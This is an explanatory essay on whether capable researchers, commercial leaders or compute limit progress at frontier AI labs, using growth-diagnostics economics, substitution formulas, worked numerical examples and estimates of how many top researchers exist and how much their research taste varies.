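# Are researchers or commercial leaders the binding constraint on building advanced AI?

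## The claim and where it comes from

Companies that build advanced AI models need researchers to improve the models, executives to raise money and decide how to spend it, and a very large amount of computing power. Some prominent people in the industry believe that researchers are the scarce input, and that a small number of very good ones set the speed of AI progress, while executives and capital are comparatively easy to find. If they are right, researchers are what economists would call the *binding constraint*, the input that would raise output most if it alone were increased.

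*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a June essay on how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive, argued that large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are not artificial general intelligence (AGI) and never will be. AGI means roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety in Boston, wrote that no existing AI could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without a human stepping in. He put the view most bluntly when pressed in the comments, where he said he expected language models to still fail at this in 25 years.

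One commenter replied that this was the wrong skill to pick. The commenter argued that an AI version of an AI researcher would be enough, and that creating superintelligence (AI that reasons much better and faster than humans in nearly every field) requires "a billion of Ilya Sutskevers", not a billion Sam Altmans.

Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sutskever is a researcher who co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, an image-recognition result that helped start the present boom in neural networks. He then co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. The commenter used the two men as types, the dealmaker and the scientist, but their careers don't fit those types neatly. Sutskever took part in the brief removal of Altman as chief executive. He later left and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, so he now raises money too.

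The commenter wanted to know which human skill an AI system must have before it can speed up AI development. Whether a shortage of researchers or of leaders limits AI companies today is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. If executives who can secure a gigawatt of electricity are rarer than good researchers, AI companies are short of leaders, but an AI system with no commercial sense might still speed up their experiments. If companies lack researchers instead, a billion artificial ones would end that shortage, and some other input would become the limit (Byrnes's own response was to ask what the billion Sutskevers would spend their time on). Evidence about hiring in 2026 therefore bears only indirectly on the future of automated research.

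### What goes into a model

Researchers choose which ideas to try, design the training methods and experiments, and interpret the results. People in the field call skill at choosing ideas *research taste*. The claim concerns a narrow group, here called *capable researchers*, who can advance the most capable models rather than only reproduce or apply known methods. A *commercial leader* is the founder or executive who raises money, secures computing power, recruits, and commits the company to a direction. *Compute* is the computing power a company uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. *Capital* is the money that pays for the other inputs.

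In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) named two requirements for building a leading model, compute and great researchers. He asked Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, why Meta, which owns Facebook, had both but still didn't have one. Bosworth added great data to the list.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, recalled in October 2026 that the company had to commit something like "$100 billion or $200 billion" to infrastructure before anyone knew whether its AI effort would work. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that his finance chief warned him more than once how much a failure would cost. Even extraordinary salaries look modest beside such sums, and The Information reported that Zuckerberg called the pay of the best researchers "quite small"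 compared with the investment in data centres. He also presented the data centres as a way to attract researchers, since Meta could offer each of them more compute. The two inputs are therefore not independent, because the money a leader spends on compute also helps to recruit researchers.

### The argument in three premises

Stated with some care, the case for researchers as the binding constraint runs like this:

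1. Progress in AI needs new technical ideas, and judgement about which of them to pursue.
2. Few people can supply these, and a larger number of ordinary researchers does not make up for the lack of excellent ones.
3. Commercial leaders and money are easier to find, or to replace, than such people.

All three have to hold, and even then the conclusion is only that researchers are a tighter constraint than leaders or money. Compute is counted here as something money buys, which is fair as long as companies can buy all the chips and electricity they want.

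**New ideas.** Premise 1 should be judged by how much of companies' past gains came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, and by whether larger runs still bring improvements. Sutskever is the best-known advocate of new ideas. In a November 2025 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling", in which progress came mainly from more compute and data, and that the field was now returning to an age of research. The Decoder (2025) also reported his later written clarification that scaling up current methods will keep producing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. This is much milder than claiming that compute no longer matters. Sutskever also runs a company that promotes itself entirely on its research, so he has reason to favor research.

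Byrnes, at whom the Sutskever comment was aimed, goes much further. He thinks AGI will come from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results openly. He guesses that once their new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work, and that training a human-level system will take about one consumer gaming graphics card. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. If he is right, executives and data centres hardly affect the outcome, and the decisive researchers may not work at a *frontier lab*, one of the companies training models at or near the best current level.

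He takes the human brain as proof that a far more efficient learning algorithm exists and that it is simple enough to fit in the genome. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave a reply that seems right. The core of a modern language model is also simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to present systems took many years of research and development. A simple idea can still take an enormous amount of experiment to find and refine. The same commenter expected any new approach to work first at massive computational scale, and only later on cheap hardware. If most of the labour is in refining ideas, premise 1 holds in a weaker form, in which progress needs ideas but also needs the machines and the many people who turn them into something useful.

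**Few people, and no substitute for them.** The evidence that bears on premise 2 includes counts of qualified researchers, measures of how much their output varies, and the record of what happens to a lab when one of them leaves. Public statements are mostly impressions. Çıtak (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said on the *No Priors* podcast in June 2026 that AI breakthroughs do not require large teams, and that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers would be enough. He was discussing Biohub, the nonprofit medical research organisation he runs with his wife, Priscilla Chan, though the remark spread widely as a comment on the AI industry. In *Biohub* (2026), a transcript of the episode, he explains that Biohub's models are smaller than language models and that data constrains the work even more than the cost of computing does. A couple of dozen people may be enough for that work but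 too few to train a frontier language model.

Zuckerberg had earlier named a larger number for Meta's own lab. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'* quoted him in September 2025 as wanting "50 to 100 people" rather than many hundreds. His reason was that one person who does not pull their weight does outsized damage in a group that size. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described a core team with a very flat structure, which Zuckerberg likened to a group science project. This is the most useful version of premise 2 because it includes a mechanism. If a weak colleague slows down strong ones, extra staff can lower output, and hiring more people cannot make up for a shortage of excellent ones. But this is one executive's account of one lab, given a few months after he had begun recruiting for it.

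Altman cannot be counted as a supporter of premise 2, though he is often cited as one because of an August 2025 interview with the broadcaster CNBC. He did speak of a "medium-sized handful of people" who might find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, but he was describing the bet that companies make when they offer enormous sums to star researchers. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) also reports his own estimate, which was that many thousands of people could probably do this work, and perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands. He said some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names". He had an interest in saying so, since Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time.

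Altman's figure of 100,000 is much higher than other estimates. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that companies are competing for fewer than 1,000 top AI research scientists worldwide. An investor writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, repeated a technologist's remark that "maybe 100 people" know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and added that the number had since grown. Much of the gap probably arises because the smaller estimates cover people who have already done the work at a leading lab, while Altman's covers people who could do it if somebody found them and gave them the chance. If he is right, experience is scarce, and frontier labs could give it to more people than they do now.

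**Leaders and money.** Premise 3 needs different evidence: what happens to companies that change their chief executive, how readily investors supply funds, and whether firms with good researchers and plenty of money still fall behind. The investor's essay, Brookings' *Researchers United?*, comes closest to defending this premise. Written in early 2025, it urged readers to pay less attention to the famous heads of AI companies and more to the people who build the models. It argues that losing staff can be fatal to an AI lab because few people can extend what the best models do, whereas thousands could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company. Standout researchers were already earning $5 million or more a year.

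That argument is about power inside companies, which is related to, but different from, the question of what limits progress. Workers can be hard to replace without being the input a company most needs more of. The essay also concedes that leaders control the budgets, that training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that others replace employees who resign in protest.

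One of the essay's examples works against premise 3. As proof of what AI staff can do, the essay recalls that employees threatened to leave en masse when their board fired the boss, and succeeded in bringing him back. This was Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023. The researchers and their colleagues did have power, but they used it to reinstate a chief executive, which suggests that he was not easy to replace.

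A similar difficulty comes up in the thread under Byrnes's essay, where another reader called his company test absurd as a standard for AGI because very few humans can build a billion-dollar business, and those who can take years to do it. Byrnes answered that he had meant it as an example of something AI obviously cannot do yet, not as a definition. If the reader is right about humans, people like Altman are rare too. But there could still be enough of them for the handful of companies that want them, since a lab needs only one chief executive and, even on Zuckerberg's count, at least 50 researchers.

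Altman has lately begun to value commercial insight more. In September, *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (Axios, 2026) quoted him as saying that technical talent had long been the most important ingredient in a founding team, and that he would now also fund people who understand their users deeply and cannot code at all. He was talking about start-ups that build on AI, where a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can supply much of the technical skill, so his remarks do not show that such people could found a frontier lab.

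### Two rival views

Some would argue that leadership matters most, because good researchers and ample compute achieve little without good direction from the top. Bosworth's explanation of Meta's troubles supports this view. By his account, the company put all its effort into one model, Llama 3, without noticing that it had used up the exploratory work meant for the next, and Llama 4 was behind its rivals on reasoning when it came out. Kantrowitz reports that Bosworth credits the recovery to Zuckerberg's personal attention, though Zuckerberg focused on getting compute and researchers.

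The other rival view is that compute is the scarce input, and people who stress talent often partly agree. In the same conversation in which he said that a couple of dozen researchers were enough, Zuckerberg said that every lab in every field probably feels short of computing power, according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*. Altman traced the shortage back to energy in an October 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. The topics listed for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025) include why energy is "the binding constraint to chip-building".

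## What it means for a constraint to bind

Researchers, leaders and compute can't all be what AI companies most need more of. The economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) faced a similar problem in *Growth Diagnostics*, which asks why the same reforms helped some developing countries a lot and others only a little. They argued that the most important obstacle differs from country to country. Since a government can push through only so many reforms, it should begin with the obstacle whose removal would help most.

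In their model, each obstacle has what economists call a *shadow price*, which is the gain in welfare from reducing that obstacle slightly, ignoring any effect on the other obstacles. The most binding constraint is the obstacle with the highest shadow price, and an obstacle with a shadow price of zero does not bind. For an AI lab, the shadow price of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, regardless of what the lab pays for that unit.

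The binding constraint is the input that would raise a lab's output most if the lab had, say, twice as much of it and the same amount of everything else. This definition uses equal percentage increases because researchers and computer chips are such different units that comparing one more of each means little. It does not account for cost. Doubling a frontier lab's compute costs far more than doubling its research staff, so a company may sensibly hire first even if more compute would speed up its work more.

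### Necessary, scarce or expensive

An input can be indispensable and still have a shadow price of zero, because a shadow price measures the gain from adding to what a lab already has. The revolt of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was about the harm from losing Altman, but a second Altman working next to the first might have added nothing. Money, too, can be mistaken for the binding constraint because it is indispensable. In a later paper on growth diagnostics, Hausmann and Tapia write that finance, a necessary input for production, has often received more attention than it deserved. They also found it harder to rule finance out as the constraint than to make a case for it.

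An input can be scarce without being the binding constraint, as Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco's comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows. In the 1990s both countries had low savings and little schooling by Latin American standards. Brazil needed more of both. It borrowed abroad until investors thought it close to bankruptcy, its real overnight interest rate went above 30% in 1998, and education brought some of the highest returns in Latin America. El Salvador lacked investments worth making, so more savings would not have helped it much. Its interest rates were among the lowest in the region, its banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, and its returns to schooling were below the regional average. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed.

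Fortune's figure of fewer than 1,000 top AI research scientists shows that they are scarce, but a scarce input is not always the binding constraint. Suppose a lab employs 60 of them and their experiments already use all its chips. A 61st would spend much of the time waiting for chips, so the lab would gain more from buying extra chips than from hiring another scientist.

Expense can also be a misleading sign of the binding constraint. Hausmann and colleagues warn against starting with the largest distortion in an economy, because a very high tax may fall on something that hardly affects growth. Meta's data centres cost far more than its researchers, but another data centre would probably not have made up for the exploratory work that, by Bosworth's account, was missing from Llama 4. High pay for researchers is ambiguous as well, since a company may bid for a star partly to keep that person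 from a rival. A moderately priced input can also be the binding constraint. If a chip-maker rations its chips at a list price, that price can stay moderate even though labs would pay much more for the next batch. According to the Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group at Harvard, the binding constraint will "usually be short in supply and therefore high in price", which allows for such exceptions.

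### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a shortage of one input holds back a whole lab depends on how well the others can make up for it. Two extreme cases with invented numbers show the range. In one, every researcher needs exactly 1,000 chips, and neither is any use without the other. Output is then

Y = min(R, C/1,000)

where Y is output, R is the number of researchers, C is the number of chips, and "min" means the smaller of the two. With 100 researchers and 50,000 chips, output is 50. Hiring adds nothing, because half the researchers are already idle, while each further 1,000 chips adds 1. Only the scarcest input matters in this case of *fixed proportions*. Once the lab has 100,000 chips, further chips add nothing unless it also hires.

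At the other extreme, either input can replace the other, so Y = R + C/1,000. The same lab now produces 150, and another researcher adds 1 however many chips it has. A shortage of researchers is no great obstacle, since the lab can buy chips instead.

Actual research lies somewhere between. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give reasons for leaning either way. Good researchers can save compute by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, but sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test the ideas in experiments that use a great deal of it. Whitfill and Wu represent the trade-off with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) formula, a standard tool in economics that covers both extremes and everything in between. They use two inputs, compute and cognitive labour. With commercial leaders as a third, the formula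 becomes

Y = (aR^ρ + bL^ρ + cC^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is again output. R, L and C now stand for the amounts of capable researchers, commercial leadership and compute, each as a multiple of some reference level. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and express how much each input counts. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and ρ (rho) is shorthand for the fraction on the right. When σ is close to zero, the inputs work in fixed proportions. When σ is very large, the formula approaches a weighted sum. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the product R^a × L^b × C^c instead.

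### A worked example

Suppose the three inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the inputs, an average in which the smallest number counts most:

Y = 3 / (1/R + 1/L + 1/C)

Suppose a lab has researchers at 0.5, and leaders and compute at 2 each. Its output is 3/(2 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1. Doubling researchers raises output to 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5. Doubling leaders raises it only to 3/(2 + 0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.09, and doubling compute has the same effect. Even unlimited leadership and compute together would raise output to at most 1.5, the same as doubling researchers.

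Researchers are the binding constraint in this lab, but they stop being the constraint if the lab hires enough of them. In the table, leaders and compute stay at 2 and only the number of researchers rises.

| Researchers | Output | After doubling researchers | After doubling leaders (or compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 (+50%) | 1.09 (+9%) |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.40 (+20%) | 2.40 (+20%) |
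| 8 | 2.67 | 2.82 (+6%) | 3.43 (+29%) |

At a level of 2, the three inputs are equally tight. At 8, more compute or better leadership would help far more than further hiring, and no number of researchers could lift output above 3. Something similar happened in the Dominican Republic, which grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms and then had a banking crisis. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that growth raises the shadow prices of other constraints, such as weak institutions, and that one of these may eventually become binding.

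The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI systems that improve AI, calculates how fast progress could go if cognitive labour grew without limit while compute stayed the same, giving the two equal weight. The limit is twice the present pace at an elasticity of 0.5 and 32 times the present pace at 0.83. If labour only doubles, progress is 1.33 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 1.40 times as fast at the higher one. The difference in elasticity therefore hardly matters to a lab hiring this year, but it matters enormously for a forecast about millions of artificial researchers.

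At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears. The lab in the example starts with an output of 1.26 (the cube root of 0.5 × 2 × 2), and doubling any one input multiplies this by 1.26, to 1.59. No single input is the constraint, even though researchers are at only a quarter of the level of the other two inputs. Above 1 the order reverses, and doubling the scarcest input helps least. With σ = 2, doubling researchers raises output by 17% and doubling compute raises it by 36%, because the lab has more compute to double and can easily use it in place of people.

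Anyone who argues that researchers are the binding constraint because they are scarce is therefore assuming that σ is below 1. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, lists exposing such hidden assumptions as one of the method's main uses. This assumption may not hold for AI labs, since Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall above or below 1 depending on how they model the role of compute.

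People who see leadership as the binding constraint can fairly object that the example holds researchers and compute fixed while leadership doubles, even though much of a leader's job is to bring in both. If better leadership also doubled the lab's compute, output would rise from 1 to 1.2 instead of 1.09, and if it doubled the researchers as well, output would double. The formula attributes these additional gains to the other inputs. Whether the leader should get the credit depends on whether someone else could have raised the money and done the recruiting, which the formula doesn't measure.

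### Returns to headcount

Research may also speed up less than in proportion to the effort that goes into it. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in a second formula, for the rate at which a lab's algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the present quality of the algorithms, and F is the combined research effort, which takes the place of Y in the CES formula. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. φ (phi) describes whether further improvements become easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better, with harder meaning a value below 1. The exponent λ (lambda) represents the penalty for working in parallel and is at most 1. It measures the *returns to headcount*, how much faster research goes with more people. (*Growth Diagnostics* uses the same letter for the shadow price, which is a different thing.)

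If λ is 0.5, a lab that quadruples its researchers, along with everything they need to stay busy, works twice as fast, since 4^0.5 is 2. If λ were 1, it would work four times as fast. The usual explanation for a value below 1 is that people in a larger group duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. In the worked example, doubling researchers raised combined effort from 1 to 1.5. With λ at 0.5, that raises the pace of research only from 1 to 1.22, and doubling leaders instead raises it to 1.04. A low λ makes every gain smaller but doesn't change which input is the tightest constraint.

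A low λ is easy to mistake for a shortage of compute, because in both cases a lab hires many people and speeds up less than it had hoped. More chips will put the new people to work if compute is short, but if λ is low, much of their work will overlap however many chips they have.

Neither formula allows for the damage Zuckerberg worries one weak colleague can do, because in both another researcher always adds at least a little. Whitfill and Wu list uniform labour quality among their simplifications. The growth economists' framework does allow for harm. Hausmann and colleagues show that relieving one constraint can leave a country worse off if it aggravates another, for example when a government cuts the tariff on parts for an industry that protection has already made too large. Hiring could similarly harm a lab if newcomers take up the attention of its best people.

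### Four tests

Nobody can look up a shadow price, so the economists look for its symptoms. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the framework into a working method. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four tests from this tradition to judge whether a country's main problem is a lack of skills. If an input binds, its shadow price should be high, and output should move when the supply of the input moves. People should also go to some trouble to get round the shortage, and those who need little of the input should do comparatively well. For AI labs the signs would look roughly like this:

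| Test | Researchers | Commercial leaders | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | One more capable researcher noticeably speeds up a well-equipped lab | A better chief executive gets much more out of the same staff and chips | Staff have promising experiments waiting for chips |
| Output moves with the input | Models improve after strong researchers arrive and stall after they leave | A lab gains or loses ground after a change at the top | Progress speeds up when a data centre opens and slows when chips arrive late |
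| Efforts to get round it | Labs buy start-ups for their staff, train outsiders and automate research | Scientists who lack commercial skill join a large company or hire a manager | Labs design their own chips and look for methods that need fewer |
| Success of those who need little of it | Labs with few stars and huge data centres do well | Divisions of rich companies, which need not raise money, do better than independent labs | Groups that build small, specialised models flourish while frontier labs struggle |

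Santos and Hani argue that skills limit growth only if they are scarcer than the other things an economy needs. To show that researchers are the binding constraint on building advanced AI, evidence would therefore have to show that labs gain more from hiring researchers than from better leaders or more compute, not only that hiring researchers helps.

The second test is the most direct, but it works better for ruling a constraint out than for establishing one. Santos and Hani point out that Ghana expanded schooling more than Thailand did, yet income per person stagnated in Ghana and boomed in Thailand. Lack of schooling was therefore probably not Ghana's main problem. The Thai boom is harder to interpret because schooling was only one of many things that changed. The same problem arises with AI labs, since a researcher may leave a lab that is already in trouble and a new chief executive often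 arrives with new money. The third test is limited because companies try to save on anything expensive. A workaround is therefore good evidence only when they accept real losses to use it, as Brazil did when it borrowed abroad at very high interest rates.

The fourth test is illustrated by a parable of Hausmann's, which Hahn quotes in a World Bank blog post, *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Few animals thrive in the Sahara, and among those that do, camels are common and hippos very rare. Hippos need the most water and camels the least, so water probably limits animal life there. Rodrik took this to mean that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead, because those firms are like the camels. Hahn, unconvinced, replied that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested that the constraints on existing firms may differ from those that prevent new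 firms from appearing.

His distinction matters for AI. Every frontier lab has had a leader who could obtain money and compute. When Zuckerberg says that every lab probably feels short of compute, he is leaving out the labs that never opened because no one could raise the funds. Commercial leaders could thus limit how many frontier labs there are, while researchers or compute limit how fast each one moves.

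### One company or the whole field

A researcher who changes employer eases a shortage at one company and creates or worsens one at another, and the field has as many researchers as before. If two labs like the one in the worked example each have an output of 1, and half of one lab's researchers move to the other, output rises to 1.29 at the lab they join and falls to 0.6 at the lab they leave. The hiring company has good reason to regard researchers as its binding constraint, but the combined output of the two labs has dropped from 2 to 1.89 (assuming that their results simply add up). The total can rise if the labs have unequal compute. The same move from a lab with compute of 0.5 to one with 8 would raise it from 1.81 to 1.99. Moving researchers to labs with more compute can therefore speed up the field without adding anyone to it, though by much less than the hiring lab's gain suggests.

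Santos and Hani make a related distinction between a country that has too few skilled people and one whose skilled people are in the wrong place or can't get to the firms that would use them best. Altman guesses that many thousands of people could make the discoveries that labs are paying for, which suggests that AI has the second problem. If so, individual companies can be severely short of researchers while the world has plenty of potential ones.

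The claim that a few excellent researchers set the speed of AI progress is about the whole field, but much of the evidence concerns single companies, such as what a lab will pay to recruit someone or what happens to the lab when someone leaves. Compute has the same problem in the short run, when chip factories' output is limited and one lab's order delays another's.

### A month or a decade

A lab can do little to change its staff, chips or chief executive within a month, so almost anything may hold it back. Over ten years, people can train, companies can build power stations, and engineers who now apply known methods can learn to invent new ones. An input that binds tightly in 2026 may therefore hardly bind in 2036.

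Substitution also becomes easier with time. Forethought notes that most economic estimates of how well labour can replace capital cover short periods, and that longer-run estimates tend to find easier replacement. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms at first cannot make good use of a sudden increase in workers, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix. An AI lab with many researchers and few chips might likewise learn to rely on small experiments. Forethought adds that there may be several routes to better AI, and that labs can take whichever best uses what they have plenty of. That is plausible, but it assumes that one of those routes needs few large experiments, which the sceptics doubt.

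These adjustments take different amounts of time, so which ones matter depends on the forecast's date. People who have not yet begun their training can ease a shortage of researchers in the 2030s, but they will do almost nothing for a lab that hopes to automate its research by 2028.

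## How many capable researchers there are, and how much they differ

A lab that hopes to automate its research by 2028 has to hire people who already know the field, and how many there are depends on the experience required. Tens of thousands of people publish papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Perhaps 10,000 do research at frontier labs, and somewhere between 100 and 1,000 have led the training of a leading model. For premise 2 to hold, the group must be small, and its members must be better than the people just outside it in a way that extra hiring can't make up for.

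### Counting researchers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted more than 3.1 million AI papers published worldwide between 2010 and 2021, about 460,000 of them by authors at American institutions. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers, most of which had several authors. Tens of thousands is therefore a cautious estimate of the number of publishing AI researchers. But most of them work on smaller problems and have never had access to a frontier lab's chips.

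Figures for the research staff of frontier labs are rougher. Terence Coelho, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed about 10,000 in 2026, as an assumption for others to correct. Someone who answered a related question of his, without claiming inside knowledge, started from total headcounts of about 4,500 at OpenAI, 2,500 at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and 6,000 at Google DeepMind. That total of 13,000 includes lawyers and sales staff but leaves out Meta and all the Chinese labs, so 10,000 researchers is believable. Author lists don't settle the number. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model it released that January, lists about 200, but part of the difference is probably that some companies give credit more freely than others.

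The closest figures for the number of people who have led a frontier training run are the 100 in the Brookings essay and Fortune's upper limit of 1,000. The 100 is hearsay from a technologist the essay doesn't name, with no date or reasoning given. It also includes everyone who knows how to make such a model, which is a wider group than those who have led the work. Fortune's figure is based on insiders' impressions. A rough calculation with invented but reasonable numbers gives a result in the same range. If ten labs have each trained five leading models, and four people led each run, that makes 200 positions, held by fewer than 200 people because some will have led several runs.

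CSET tried to identify the leading AI researchers in the United States by listing the 100 with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest *h-index*. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each.) The lists contain 217 people in total, at least 134 of whom appear on only one list, so the three measures mostly pick out different people. Output and citations fell steeply below the top names, but the most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, and nobody can contribute much to each of that many. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired by 2022, so the lists are a poor guide to whom a lab could hire now.

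### What the best are better at

Work at a frontier lab requires at least three abilities. The first is engineering, which means writing and debugging the code for experiments. The second is running large training jobs, which means keeping tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together on clusters that Brookings describes as unlike any before them. The third is research taste, a term *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses to cover setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from results.

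These abilities probably multiply, since a well-chosen experiment is useless if the code is wrong. Someone 1.5 times as good as average at all three would then be about 3.4 times as productive. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, notes that this multiplication alone would put a few people far ahead of the rest.

People in the field disagree about which ability is scarce. Jiayi Weng, an OpenAI engineer, told the interview programme WhynotTV (2026) that ideas are easy to come up with and that what matters is how many a team can test in a given time. He thinks anyone who works in the field long enough picks up some sense of what is worth trying. If he is right, labs are short of fast engineers, and engineers are easier to find and train than people with rare scientific judgement.

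Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, see a tighter limit on what engineering can do. They divide AI research into selecting experiments and carrying them out, and guess that AI systems that coded about 100 times as fast would make progress in algorithms only about five times as fast. The experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to work out what the results meant and what to try next. A fivefold gain is large, so Weng has a point, but most of the extra coding speed would not translate into faster progress.

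Good taste can reduce the number of training runs a researcher needs. In a *yolo run* (from "you only live once"), a researcher makes many ambitious changes at once, relying on intuition. Most people would test the changes one by one. With eight changes, that takes at least eight runs, plus a ninth to check that they work together. A yolo run takes one, but if it fails, the researcher doesn't know which change caused the failure, so it is worthwhile only for someone whose guesses are usually right. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei gives a colleague's greater success with yolo runs as an example of a strength he could not acquire by imitation.

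A researcher can also get a reputation for successful yolo runs through luck. Suppose 100 researchers each try three, and every run has a 20% chance of working no matter who does it. There is a better than even chance that at least one of them will succeed all three times and look exceptionally talented.

Some of the skill is surely real, though it goes out of date as methods change. People most likely acquire it by seeing many experiments succeed and fail. If so, the number of researchers with good taste depends partly on how many chips labs let people practise on, and a lab could increase that number by letting more of its staff run experiments.

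### Ten experiments

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. If the lab hires more of the very good researchers, they all learn the same two things, so the lab still needs the star to learn the third. This illustrates premise 2, which can hold even when the difference in ability is small.

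Epoch AI's example also works only if the very good researchers all have the same blind spots. If each instead had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, one researcher would still average two insights from ten experiments, but two together would average 3.6, more than the star. Real colleagues are somewhere between identical and independent. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that researchers have some diversity, but doesn't apply this to the example.

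The illustration is more convincing if the star's advantage is in choosing experiments. Two very good researchers can write 20 proposals between them, but the lab can run only ten, and they are worse than the star at picking the best ten. Extra people then add more proposals without improving the selection.

More compute can make up for the missing star in either case. With room for 15 experiments, the very good researcher would also learn three things, so the star is worth as much to this lab as 50% more compute. Whether researchers or compute constrains the lab more then depends on which is harder for it to get.

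### Putting numbers on taste

The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project depend on how much researchers differ in taste. In their model, a lab's research effort is its average taste multiplied by its throughput of experiments. They set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone better than 99.9% of researchers at 3.7. They assume taste follows a *lognormal* distribution, in which equal steps up the scale of ability multiply taste by equal amounts. Someone one standard deviation above the median, who is better than about 84% of researchers, has a taste of about 1.5, and someone two standard deviations above has a taste of about 2.3.

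Throughput grows at best with the square root of the number of coders (λ is 0.5 by default), so raising average taste by half helps the lab as much as employing 2.25 times as many coders, or more if chips are scarce. The model thus builds in part of premise 2, that headcount is a poor substitute for quality, but the best researchers are not very exceptional in it.

Coelho asked whether contributions might instead follow the 80/20 rule, with a fifth of researchers doing four-fifths of the work. The table compares the two assumptions for 10,000 researchers. It uses the usual mathematical form of the rule, a *Pareto distribution*, in which work is divided as unequally within the top fifth as among all researchers.

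| Group | Share of all taste (AI Futures numbers) | Share of all contributions (80/20 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2,000 | 34% | 80% |
| Best 100 | 3% | 53% |
| Best 10 | 0.4% | 38% |

If the 80/20 rule holds, 100 people do half the field's work. On the AI Futures numbers, the best 100 have only 3% of the field's research taste, and losing them would make little difference. Some of this gap arises because taste is only one ability. If skill at engineering and at running large jobs varied as much as taste, and independently of it, the best researcher in 1,000 would be about ten times as productive as the median, and the best 100 would account for about 6% of the total. If the same people ranked highest in all three abilities, the best researcher in 1,000 would be about 50 times as productive as the median, and the best 100 would account for about 15% of the total, still far from half.

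Neither column rests on much evidence. Coelho posed the 80/20 rule as a question. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* comes with a warning that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The forecasters used a survey with 12 respondents to check their assumption that taste rises about as steeply near the top as lower down. The results matched the assumption, but one of the forecasters told readers to treat the survey with great caution.

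Averaging taste across a lab's researchers is a further weakness. If a lab of 1,000 loses a researcher with a taste of 3.7 and hires a median one, its average taste falls by about a quarter of 1%. That is far too little if the lost researcher decided what the other 999 work on. A survey of lab researchers for the earlier forecast *AI 2027* points to much larger effects. According to participants in a later discussion, respondents thought that a lab of only top researchers would progress about 2.5 times as fast as a real lab and 6.25 times as fast as a lab of only median researchers. A real lab would then be 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one, whereas averaging makes it only about 9% faster. The respondents were guessing about labs that have never existed, however, and may have counted themselves among the top researchers.

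### Testing taste directly

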